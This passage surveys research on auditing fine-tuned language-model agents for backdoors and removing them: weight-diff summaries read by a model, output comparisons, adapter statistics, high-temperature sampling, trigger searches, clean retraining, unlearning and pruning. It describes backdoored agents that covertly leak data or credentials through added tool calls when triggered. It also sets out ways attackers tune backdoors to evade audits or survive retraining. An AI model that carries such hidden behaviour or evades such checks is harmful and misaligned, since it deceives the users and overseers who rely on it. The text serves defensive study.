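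A backdoored model is often slightly more likely than a clean one to start the hidden behaviour on ordinary inputs, and tests that take little compute can detect this. But an attacker who expects such a test can train the model to remove much of this difference. Weight-based audits don't rely on this difference, but most of their successes are on backdoors similar to those their developers anticipated.

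Audits also differ in what the auditor must have. A company that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model can compare the result with the original, and a site that hosts models might be able to repeat a publisher's training. Someone who downloads a finished agent may have only its weights.

### Reading the weight difference

An auditor who has a trusted original model can compute ΔW, but it consists of millions of numbers that nobody can read directly. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to condense ΔW into one page of words and asked a language model whether the page showed anything suspicious.

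Bulut worked with Gemma 3 270M, a small model trained to write code for web requests. The tasks name hosts that end in ".test". In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase makes the model write code that contacts the same host name with ".invalid" in place of ".test". In a real attack, the new address would belong to the attacker, who would receive the data the code sends.

The script starts from six example tasks with correct answers, which contain 115 distinct tokens. For each of these tokens, a, it takes the vector that represents the token and feeds it to the last processing block of the model, once with the original weights and once with the new ones. It then compares the change in the block's output with the vector E(v) of every token v in the vocabulary. Apart from some rescaling, the calculation is:

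```
δ(a) = M₁(a) − M₀(a)
score(a, v) = E(v) · δ(a)
```

M₀ and M₁ are the block's outputs before and after fine-tuning. A high score means that fine-tuning pushes the model towards v where it is about to write a. The page lists the five highest-scoring tokens for each of 40 answer tokens. For each listed token, it also gives how many of the 22 clean models that Bulut fine-tuned for reference have the same token among their top five at that point.

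On the page for one backdoored model, a row shows that fine-tuning makes "invalid" more likely where the model is about to write "test", which happens in none of the 22 clean models. The redirect is recognisable only from which word becomes more likely and where, because the size of the effect is not unusual. The row scored 9.9 on Bulut's measure of how far a model departs from the clean ones, while the top rows of the clean models scored between 5.8 and 14.2.

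A second table on the page covers every layer, but only the directions along which each matrix's output changed most.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, reviewed each page along with the six tasks and a brief that stated in a few sentences what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flagged a model if it estimated a more than 50% chance that the fine-tuning had made a security-relevant change the brief didn't cover. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%), describing the redirect correctly in all 40, and 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). It flagged none of the 47 backdoored models when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, but 41 when Bulut instead deleted the same number of other rows.

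The reviewer's results may be due mostly to the page rather than to how the reviewer read it. A short script that looks for new words in host names and paths also flagged 40 of the backdoored models, though it raised 26 false alarms instead of 7. On a broader measure of accuracy, the reviewer scored four percentage points higher than the script, a difference that could be due to chance. Without such a page, a language model did much worse at judging models one at a time. In Bulut's earlier pilot, a leading model that received the raw weights and could write its own analysis code flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models this way, although it picked out the backdoored model in all 17 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model.

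Extra clean training data seems to make the redirect harder to find. Every backdoored model was trained on 200 poisoned examples, 400 clean web tasks and a varying number of general coding examples. The reviewer flagged 15 of 16 models trained with 300 general examples, and 11 of 16 trained with 4,800. The counts are small, but most of the missed models' pages had only one or two rows that showed the redirect, which is consistent with this. Extra clean data also did little to stop models from learning a backdoor in the experiments on planting a leak.

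### Why the brief matters

The same weight change can be an attack or an update the company ordered. Suppose the shop moves its servers to a new domain and asks its supplier for a model that uses the new addresses. A correct model then redirects requests much as a backdoored one would, and ΔW does not show who asked for the redirection. A tool-call monitor has the same problem when it must decide whether a customer authorised a transfer.

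Bulut had each backdoored model reviewed under three briefs. The first said that the fine-tuning should not change where requests go, and the reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 models. It flagged only 1 when the brief allowed a redirect to ".invalid", and 42 when the brief allowed a redirect to some other domain. All three verdicts were right for 39 models. A detector that only outputs a suspicion score would have to give the same answer in all three cases.

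The brief also made the task easier. It stated that requests should go to the same hosts as before, which pointed the reviewer to exactly the kind of change the main backdoor makes. A brief for a customer service agent would have to cover many more kinds of harm.

The page can't show the trigger either, because the script examines each token on its own. A reviewer can't tell whether the redirect always happens or happens only when a secret phrase appears. If the shop had ordered the redirect, a model that redirected only when the phrase appeared would pass this audit.

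### What the weight summary missed

The reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. The adapters changed only the model's attention matrices, which control how it combines information from different parts of the text. They left the processing block that the script examines unchanged, so one of the page's two tables was empty. The other table listed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 adapters. Bulut notes that the result covers only one kind of page and two adapter designs. The adapters in *SilentCall* also changed the processing blocks, so the empty table would have had entries for them, but nobody has tested this.

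Detection also depended on the kind of backdoor. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 redirects to a destination that Bulut hadn't used when designing the page, and 11 of 16 redirects to a look-alike domain. It flagged 6 of 15 models that made an extra request alongside the right one, and described the extra request correctly in only one case. It never flagged a model that changed a single character of the host name.

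The extra request is the closest match to the leaks in the shop and in *SilentCall*, where the agent does its job and adds one more call. Another of Bulut's tests had a similar result. Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, proposed eight further backdoors, including one that adds a callback address to each web request, and the reviewer flagged two of them. The page works best when a backdoor replaces one word with another at a place the script examines, which an added action often doesn't do.

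In a small test on a 1-billion-parameter model, the audit flagged all 9 backdoored versions and none of the 27 clean ones. The choice of reviewer mattered more. Gemini 4 Argon did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on the main backdoor, but a smaller model that Bulut ran locally flagged none of the 47.

### Running both models on ordinary tasks

An auditor who has the original model can also compare its token predictions with those of the fine-tuned model. In Bulut's version, both models read the six example tasks with their correct answers, so neither has to generate text. At each position, a script records the tokens that the fine-tuned model makes at least twice as likely as the original does, and keeps those that recur in at least three tasks. The comparison takes twelve runs, and the same reviewer then reads the list of tokens.

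The reviewer found 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. It also flagged 1 of 240 ordinary clean models and 1 of 48 clean adapters. The reviewer and the weight summary disagreed on so few full fine-tunes that the reviewer's advantage there could be chance, but its advantage on adapters is large.

None of the six tasks contained the trigger. The comparison works because training on the poisoned examples also made "invalid" somewhat more likely when the trigger was absent, though the model still rarely wrote it.

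Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, support this result and show its weakness. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5 4B and compared methods that look for differences in weights, activations (the model's internal signals as it reads) and outputs. Each method produced ranked lists of words, and the researchers checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked. On unmodified backdoors, a plain comparison of outputs did as well as any other method.

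The researchers then trained a version of each backdoor to behave like the original model on inputs without the trigger. This pushed the word that revealed the backdoor far down the lists produced by comparing outputs and activations. The researchers' best weight-based method, which estimates how the later layers would turn a change in the weights into words, still ranked such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. A different modification hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods but not from the others, and no single method withstood both modifications.

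The word lists can't yet be used to detect backdoors, because the researchers had to know which word to look for. High rankings can also be misleading. For some backdoors, one method ranked the trigger first or second among all tokens, but it ranked the trigger just as high in a clean control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method had found text that the model learned to recognise, whether or not that text triggered anything harmful.

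### Repeating the training

Fine-tuning always changes a model's weights, so the size of the change means little without a baseline. Pallakonda and colleagues used the clean control models from *SilentCall* as that baseline.

To measure drift, they compared the distribution of values in each weight matrix with the distribution in the original model, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

```
D = max over x of |F_tuned(x) − F_original(x)|
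```

F(x) is the share of weights in the matrix that are no larger than x. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The audit takes the largest D of any matrix.

| Model | Clean control | Backdoored | Ratio | Ratio after equal training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The clean 8B model drifted about four times as far as the backdoored 4B model, so no fixed limit on drift would work for both sizes. The ratio of a model's drift to that of a matched control is more informative, but part of it comes from longer training, since the backdoored models had twice as much data and trained for twice as many steps. When Pallakonda and colleagues compared the models after the same number of steps, the ratios fell.

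One suggested test treats a ratio above 1.3 as suspicious. The 8B model falls below that threshold after equal training, so detecting it depends on a second measure, which compares activations on ordinary prompts. That measure barely distinguished the two versions of the 4B model. Each size had only one clean control, so nobody knows how much the drift varies between clean models trained with different random seeds, or how many false alarms a threshold of 1.3 would produce.

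The audit also detects extra learning of any kind. Teaching the agent an additional harmless skill might produce the same drift, but the experiment didn't include a model trained this way. The auditor would also have to trust the publisher's description of the training. Pallakonda and colleagues haven't tested how inaccurate that description can be before the comparison fails.

The control in the experiment also matched the suspect model more closely than a hosting site's control normally could, because it used the suspect's own clean conversations. An auditor would have to identify the poisoned conversations before they could build such a control.

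### Learning from example backdoors

An auditor with a collection of backdoored models can train a classifier to recognise others. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) did this for LoRA adapters in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, and their classifier made no errors on the adapters they held back for testing.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method uses the fact that any weight difference is a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one pattern in the input and pushes the output in one direction, with a strength measured by its singular value, σ. The researchers expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in a few strong parts, because it links one trigger to one response. Learning to answer questions or write code should spread the change more evenly.

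They examined the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in one layer of each adapter and computed five statistics for each matrix:

| Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Largest singular value, σ₁ | Strength of the strongest part |
| Frobenius norm | Overall size of the change |
| Concentration, σ₁ / Σσ | Share of the total that belongs to the strongest part |
| Entropy, −Σ π log π, where π = σ / Σσ | How evenly the change is spread |
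| Kurtosis | How many individual entries are extreme |

For example, an adapter with singular values 8, 1, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 0.73 and an entropy of 0.89. An adapter with values 3, 3, 3 and 2 has the same total, but its concentration is 0.27 and its entropy is 1.37.

Four matrices with five statistics each give 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each detector then correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new backdoored ones. With no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

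The detectors were tested on new adapters, but the poisoned ones had the same two kinds of trigger as those used in training (a rare string and a short phrase) and the same poisoning rates (1%, 3% and 5%). The clean test adapters came from four datasets that had also supplied clean adapters for training. The 100% therefore measures how well each detector recognises new adapters of the kinds it was trained on.

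Nobody has tested these detectors on a data leak, and there are reasons to expect worse results. The approach assumes a simple link between trigger and response, but producing a leaking tool call with the right arguments is more complex than producing a fixed word. It also examines attention matrices in a fairly late layer, whereas the largest drift in the *SilentCall* models was in the processing blocks of early layers. The *SilentCall* adapters had rank 64, and the detector's tests covered ranks only up to 32. Even for the attacks tested, the signature doesn't seem to be universal, since the statistic that best separated clean from backdoored adapters differed between model families.

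Another possible, simpler explanation for the perfect score is that the detector learned to recognise training datasets rather than backdoors. The paper lists the datasets used for the clean adapters but gives only the triggers and poisoning rates for the backdoored ones, which may all have been trained on one or two datasets. Clean controls with the same training data as the backdoored adapters would rule this out.

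Attackers can also edit a model's weights directly, without fine-tuning. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained a similar classifier on five statistics from one layer of whole models. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With only 31 clean models, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The classifier doesn't need the original version of the model under audit, but they trained and tested it on the same family of edits. The result doesn't show whether it can detect a backdoor planted by fine-tuning.

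### With only the weights

Someone with nothing but the finished model can still run it in unusual conditions. Pallakonda and colleagues gave the *SilentCall* agents ordinary requests, with no trigger, at a high temperature, T, which makes unlikely tokens more common:

```
p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Here z is the model's score for a token. Suppose the token that starts the leak scores 8 points below the token that carries on normally. The model then starts the leak about once in 3,000 tries at a temperature of 1, and about once in 56 at a temperature of 2.

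The experiment showed the same pattern. The backdoored agents leaked on at most 0.6% of untriggered requests at temperature zero and, depending on the version, on 2.1–4.1% at temperature 2.0. The clean controls produced no leaks in 12,000 attempts at the two highest temperatures. At a leak rate of 2.1%, an auditor who took 150 samples would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one leak.

The auditor would still have to recognise the leaking call. Pallakonda and colleagues searched for a storage address they already knew, so the clean models' perfect record was almost guaranteed, because a clean model would have had to invent that exact address to be flagged. An auditor who doesn't know the address needs a general detector of dangerous calls. The tool-call monitor from the same study could serve, but its false positive rate of 1.73% is close to the 2–4% signal, and the rate could be higher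 on the disordered output of a model at temperature 2.0. Looking for a single recurring, unexplained destination might work better, but nobody has tested this.

High-temperature sampling also depends on the trace that Petrowitsch and colleagues showed an attacker can suppress. In *SilentCall*, a round of reinforcement learning that penalised leaks in other years lowered the 4B model's rate from 3.0% to 2.1%. The researchers weren't trying to defeat the audit, and an attacker who was might lower the rate further.

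In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) used test prompts to look for backdoors in adapters for a classifier that detects prompt injections. The study therefore also shows that an attacker can backdoor a guardrail. Prompts containing tokens similar to those in the trigger separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly. Prompts without such tokens found most of the backdoored adapters, also with no false positives. But an auditor can't choose prompts similar to a trigger without some idea of what it is.

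### Searching for the trigger

An auditor who found the trigger could confirm the backdoor by activating it and observing the model's behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tries to reconstruct the trigger. According to Bulut, the method uses training examples that the model leaks, as well as the model's output probabilities and attention. The idea is that a model may have memorised some of its poisoned examples and will repeat parts of them if an auditor samples enough text.

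In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) ran a small test inspired by this method on a model backdoored with poisoned data. The hidden response appeared in 31 of 39 samples, but the trigger appeared in none. Leaked text might therefore show an auditor what a backdoored model will do but not what triggers it. The same test recovered nothing from a model whose weights Tanveer had edited directly.

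Tanveer also built a scanner that tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers and checks whether the model responds with a request to run a program, download a file or take a similar action. The scanner never executes these requests. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", because rare tokens produced odd activations in them too.

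The stronger verdict was therefore reliable in this test, although Tanveer had refined the rules using the same models. The weaker verdict was useless. No model received the verdict "clean", so the scanner can't be used to approve a model for deployment. It also searches only among unusual tokens, so it would probably miss a trigger such as a date or a line of administrative text.

A weight-based rule still raised a false alarm when Tanveer gave it the original model for comparison. It flagged a harmless fine-tune along with two backdoored models. The most extreme change in the harmless model was 14.1 standard deviations, close to the 14.6 in the model backdoored with poisoned training data.

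General-purpose AI models can also carry out an audit. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, up to two hours with each of 114 edited and 103 clean models. Both auditors could inspect the weights and run the model. GPT-6 Astra flagged 83 of the edited models and only 1 of the clean ones, but gave no verdict on the other 102 clean models. A company that waited for its approval would have deployed nothing. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 96 clean models but also cleared 47 edited ones, so a company that relied on its verdicts would have deployed 41% of the edited models.

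### The theoretical limit

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that tests of behaviour can't find every backdoor in a classifier. Their proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer if so. An auditor without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an input. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure.

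That construction doesn't hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights, because the signature check has to be in the model. The proof that an attacker can also deceive an auditor who reads the weights covers only models whose first layer consists of random features, where training adjusts only how the model combines them. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but tampers with the random numbers it uses. For one type of random feature, the proof assumes that the continuous learning with errors problem is hard to solve, and for the other, that sparse principal component analysis is.

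Developers don't fine-tune agents this way, and an attacker who only supplies poisoned traces doesn't control the random numbers, so this result doesn't cover the leaks in the shop or in *SilentCall*.

### Attackers who know the audit

A more immediate weakness is that few of these audits have been tested against an attacker who knows how they work. Bulut didn't run such a test, Pallakonda and colleagues don't report one, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker isn't trying to avoid their detector. Petrowitsch and colleagues did test evasion, and every type of comparison they tried failed against at least one of their modifications. Because different modifications defeated different methods, using a weight-based and an output-based audit together should make evasion harder. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't build a backdoor that combined the two modifications, so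 it isn't known how much harder.

The table lists the audits by what the auditor needs. The tests used different models and backdoors, so the rates don't show which method is best. Only the two *SilentCall* audits were tested on agents that had learned to leak data through an added tool call.

| Audit | What the auditor needs | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of ΔW, read by a language model (Bulut) | Original model, clean reference fine-tunes, a brief | 40 of 47 full fine-tunes, 0 of 48 adapters | 7 of 320 full fine-tunes, 0 of 48 adapters |
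| Comparison of outputs, read by a language model (Bulut) | The same, and a way to run both models | 46 of 47 full fine-tunes, 41 of 48 adapters | 1 of 240 full fine-tunes, 1 of 48 adapters |
| Weight drift (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Original model and the training recipe | Drift 1.46 and 2.20 times that of a clean control | Not measured, only one control per model size |
| Statistics of LoRA adapters (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per model family | 50 of 50 in each of three families | 0 of 50 in each of three families |
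| Statistics of directly edited models (Zeng and colleagues) | Examples of edited and clean models | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| High-temperature sampling (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The weights and a way to recognise the leak | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra (Zeng and colleagues) | The weights | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103, with no verdict on the other 102 |
| Search for triggers among rare tokens (Tanveer) | The weights | 4 of 5 "backdoored", 1 "suspicious" | 0 of 17 "backdoored", all 17 "suspicious" |

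## Removing a backdoor by further training or pruning

A developer who finds a backdoor can discard the model and start again from a trusted one. If audits find nothing, or there is no trusted replacement, the developer can train the model on clean data in the hope of overwriting any backdoor. This sometimes works. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) cut a credential leak this way from 100% of triggered tasks to between 7% and 20%. But when Boisvert and colleagues tried it, their shop agents still leaked in more than 90% of tasks.

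### Why clean data may miss the backdoor

Models often lose abilities that later training doesn't exercise, because each update changes weights that many behaviours share. A leak might fade this way, since training on clean data never reinforces it.

However, training on clean data never penalises the leak either, because the data contains no examples of how to act when the trigger is present. This training also has little to correct, since a backdoored agent already handles ordinary conversations normally.

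Zhan and colleagues describe the effect of a single training update with an approximation:

```
L(θ − ηC) ≈ L(θ) − η (B · C)
```

θ is the model's weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. L is the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model is very likely to leak in response to the trigger. B is the gradient of that loss (the direction in which it rises fastest), and C is the gradient of the loss on clean data. If the two gradients are unrelated, B · C is close to zero and the update barely affects the backdoor. The update weakens the backdoor if B · C is negative and strengthens it if B · C is positive.

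The product was negative before clean training began in all three of the backdoored models that Zhan and colleagues measured. This is probably because triggered and untriggered tasks share most of their context, so reinforcing the normal action also makes it more likely when the trigger is present. Clean data therefore worked against these backdoors, at least at first. The approximation covers only one small training step, so it can't predict the result of thousands of updates.

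### Agents that kept leaking

Boisvert and colleagues started with heavily poisoned agents. Poisoned samples made up 50% of the training data for the shop agents and 25% for the website agents. They then fine-tuned the shop agents on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, of which 70 came from τ-bench's airline tasks and the rest from a public collection of tool calls. They fine-tuned the website agents on the original training data without the poisoned samples.

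The shop agents still leaked in over 90% of tasks, and the website agents in 100%, while task success rose at first. Training a LoRA adapter on 500 or 1,000 clean examples left the attack success rate against the 7B shop agent at 100%.

The shop experiment was a weak test of whether clean data can overwrite a backdoor, because the clean training was so light. Boisvert and colleagues planted the backdoor with about 900 updates at a learning rate of 0.00001. Even the largest clean dataset gave only about 310 updates, at a tenth of that rate. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough idea of how far training can move the weights, and the result is about 30 times as large for planting the backdoor as for the clean training.

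The learning rate for the LoRA adapter was 0.00001, which also seems low. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, one backdoor installed by training an adapter at three times that rate worked only 35% of the time, so 0.00001 may be too low to remove a backdoor.

The website result is stronger evidence that a backdoor can persist through further training. Boisvert and colleagues used learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00002 for all their website training, so a much lower rate during the clean training can't explain why the leak remained. The clean data also came from the same source as the poisoned data, which should have given it a better chance of overwriting the leak.

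Heavy poisoning may have helped the backdoors last. The shop agents had trained on 2,000 poisoned conversations, 20 times the number that had been enough for 97% attack success. With success already so close to 100%, the rate can't show how much the extra examples strengthened the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors survived clean training better. They gave the same clean training to versions of a model that differed in how likely they were to leak after the trigger. Afterwards, the versions with the weakest backdoors still leaked in 23% of triggered tests, and those with the strongest in up to 95%.

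But heavy poisoning doesn't guarantee that a backdoor persists. Zhan and colleagues also poisoned half of the data they used to plant theirs, and they still removed most of the leak. The shop would learn more by taking an agent trained on 100 poisoned conversations and fine-tuning it on clean data at the original learning rate.

### When clean training removed most of the leak

Zhan and colleagues worked with agents that fix software bugs. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent upload a file of credentials to the attacker's server. They planted the backdoor with 1,000 updates, then ran 3,000 updates on 5,000 clean traces at the same peak learning rate, followed by reinforcement learning on other bug-fixing tasks.

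| Model | Attack success before clean training | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each rate comes from 100 triggered tests, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful. The 30B model is also a poor example of a stealthy backdoor, because a buyer would have noticed its drop in performance. The original model solved 33.7% of a set of benchmark tasks, and the backdoored one solved only 6.7%.

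More training on the same traces hardly helped. Another 3,100 updates reduced the 7B model's attack success from 20% to 17%, and training further left it at 16%. When Zhan and colleagues switched to 4,871 traces that the model hadn't trained on, attack success fell to 2%. The original traces may have helped less because a model that already fits its training data has small clean gradients, which make B · C small too. But the new traces also differed in recording failed attempts at fixing bugs, so the experiment doesn't show that novelty caused the drop.

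The outcome also varied widely between similar experiments. With an earlier split of the data and the same training settings, clean fine-tuning left attack success at 40% for the 7B model and 49% for the 3B model, instead of 20% and 8%. A developer therefore can't assume that the same amount of clean training will work as well elsewhere as it did in one experiment.

Even a low remaining leak rate can be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one leak of a working password. If an agent leaks in 8% of triggered tasks and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 32 such tasks is 93% (1 − 0.92³²).

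### From Sleeper Agents to reinforcement learning on tasks

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws when the prompt gave a certain year, then tried to remove this behaviour with standard safety training.

According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, backdoor behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to respond safely to prompts that provoke bad behaviour, may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely instead of removing the backdoor.

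The reinforcement learning in *Sleeper Agents* rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies. Zhan and colleagues note that in one configuration the model inserted flaws slightly more often after this training. Hubinger and colleagues considered random variation and improved coding ability as possible explanations.

The backdoor also remained in later experiments on agents, which rewarded them for completing tasks instead. Boisvert and colleagues at first only predicted this, but tested it in the August 2026 version of their paper. They took the 7B shop agent trained with 5% poison and gave it reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. After three passes, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. This agent had trained on only 200 poisoned conversations, so the result also shows that a backdoor can outlast some kinds of clean training with far less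 than 50% poison.

The clean tasks contained no trigger, so they did not prompt the agent to leak. Even if it had leaked, a reward for completed tasks would not have penalised the leak. Boisvert and colleagues suggest rewarding or penalising individual steps instead, but that could penalise a leak only if it occurred during training.

In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, reinforcement learning also had much less opportunity to change the model than fine-tuning did, because it ran for 150 updates at one hundredth of the learning rate. The results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning is inherently worse at removing backdoors. In one test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, the 30B model's attack success rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 test cases, the increase could be due to chance.

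*Sleeper Agents* shows that a backdoor can outlast later training, but the fine-tuning results from Zhan and colleagues show that it doesn't always do so.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Clean training after pretraining is far more extensive than a typical developer's fine-tune, so it might be more likely to remove a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested this by pretraining models on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then training them on clean data to act as command-line agents. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's code, which could, for example, steal data.

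The clean stages were supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. With a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, attack success for the 4B model was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages. It had been low before fine-tuning because the attack required the model to know the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands, which it learned from clean fine-tuning.

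These percentages count a prompt as a success if the model produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a rate of 7.6% per attempt would produce the 92% figure. The percentages therefore can't be compared with the single-attempt rates for the shop or the bug-fixing agents.

The result also depended strongly on the trigger and on how the poisoned documents presented the rule. The final rate was 10.5% with a rare string as the trigger, and 3.2% with the natural trigger but another style of document. The final rate for the natural trigger also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6B parameters to 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B. The experiment didn't include larger models, so it's unclear whether this trend continues.

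### Planting a known backdoor and unlearning it

A defender who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor fairly easily by showing the agent the trigger many times and training it to carry on normally. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tests a similar method that doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the agent to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

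The defender needs to be able to fine-tune the model and create traces for the new backdoor, but doesn't need the original model or any knowledge of the attack. The experiments used Qwen3 8B as a tool-calling agent. The attackers' payloads included sending a file to an outsider, emailing an external party, deleting files and transferring money, so the tests covered data theft.

Planting the defender's backdoor erased the attacker's in 56 of the 100 runs in which the defender's installed successfully. It left the attacker's backdoor fully active in 15 and partly active in 10. In the other 19, the agent still recognised the attacker's trigger but no longer carried out the attacker's action, and sometimes carried out the defender's instead. A defender should therefore plant a harmless action, although the experiments used harmful ones.

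Training the agent to ignore the defender's trigger removed most of the remaining backdoor behaviour. Attack success for the attacker's backdoor fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In another 18 runs, the agent learned to acknowledge the defender's trigger and refuse the harmful action, and attack success fell below 5% in 14 of them. These runs included a disproportionate share of backdoors that were less persistent to begin with, so the results are probably too optimistic.

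Unlearning lowered task success by about four percentage points when the agent learned to ignore the trigger. Planting a backdoor can lower it more. At the study's usual learning rate, agents with two of the planted backdoors completed at most 4% of ordinary tasks, though agents trained at either neighbouring rate kept much more of their ability. A defender would have to check ordinary performance after each stage.

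The main results don't include an equally long fine-tune on clean data alone, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from planting a backdoor. In all the backdoors, the agent also announced that it had detected a trigger and then acted. This similarity may have helped, since unlearning one backdoor could disrupt the others. A test on the *SilentCall* agents, which never announce their trigger, would be more convincing.

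Whether a backdoor survived also depended on small differences in how the attacker made the training traces. The researchers remade five backdoors that had survived the planting of the defender's backdoor, this time using traces from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting the defender's backdoor erased four of the five. Even where the harmful action had disappeared, the researchers found evidence of the attacker's trigger in the model's internal signals. They didn't test whether later training could bring the action back.

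### Pruning inactive neurons

Fine-pruning is meant to remove the parts of a network that the backdoor uses. The defender runs the model on clean data, removes neurons that stay inactive, and fine-tunes what remains to repair any damage. The defender needs clean data and access to the weights, but doesn't need to know the trigger. The method relies on the backdoor using neurons that ordinary inputs don't activate.

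According to the summary of earlier work in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, pruning or fine-tuning alone may fail against sophisticated backdoors, but combining them can weaken or remove some attacks. The earlier work didn't test agents that leak data through tool calls, so its results don't show how much ability such an agent would lose from this treatment.

The directly edited models built by Zeng and colleagues look like good candidates for pruning. In one 8B model, the backdoor used seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last processing block. These neurons had little effect on ordinary predictions before the edit, so removing them should barely reduce the model's abilities. Zeng and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove a particular pruning rule would remove the payload. A rule would have to identify those seven among many other inactive neurons, or remove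 enough inactive neurons to include them.

Backdoors planted by fine-tuning are probably harder to prune. A tool call that leaks data uses the same format as a normal one and copies details from the conversation in the same way, so it may depend on neurons the agent also uses for ordinary work. Removing those neurons could stop the agent from helping customers before it stopped the leak.

Other methods try to improve on ordinary fine-tuning by mixing in weights from a clean model or by training against simulated triggers. Clean weights make a backdoor easier to remove, but a developer who has them could more simply fine-tune the clean model and discard the suspect one.

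### What a clean fine-tune tells the developer

Researchers can report that a backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 8% because they know the trigger. The shop doesn't know it, so it can't measure attack success before or after its own fine-tune. Better task scores don't show that a leak is gone.

A developer could estimate how well fine-tuning removes backdoors by planting a known backdoor in a separate copy of the model, running the usual clean training on it and measuring how much of the backdoor remains. If the test backdoor survives, the developer has good reason to distrust the procedure. Even if it disappears, an attacker's backdoor might remain, because it could be stronger or have a different kind of trigger.

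An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive the developer's training. Zhan and colleagues built such a version of their 7B model without access to the developer's data. After the same clean fine-tuning, it leaked in 74% of triggered tests, compared with 20% for the ordinary backdoored version. After reinforcement learning, both versions solved 9% of the benchmark tasks, so the developer could not have used their scores to identify the more dangerous one.

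## Combining defences in an agent pipeline

A developer who can't confirm that a backdoor is gone can still combine several defences, so that each may stop attacks the others miss. Security engineers call this defence in depth. It works best when the defences fail for different reasons, and two guardrail models probably fail for the same reason. The most dependable defences against data leaks are limits on what the agent can send and where, because they work even if nobody recognises the attack.

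### When miss rates multiply

Suppose two filters each miss 20% of leaks, and either one can block a leak by itself. A leak gets through only if both miss it:

```
P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)
```

If two filters each miss 20% of leaks and fail independently, only 4% of leaks get past both. But if the second filter misses 80% of the leaks that the first one missed, 16% get through, which is little better than using the first filter alone. If both miss exactly the same leaks, 20% get through.

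An attacker can also choose a leak that both filters miss every time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security groups, notes that attacks tuned separately against a model and its guard can defeat the two when they are used together.

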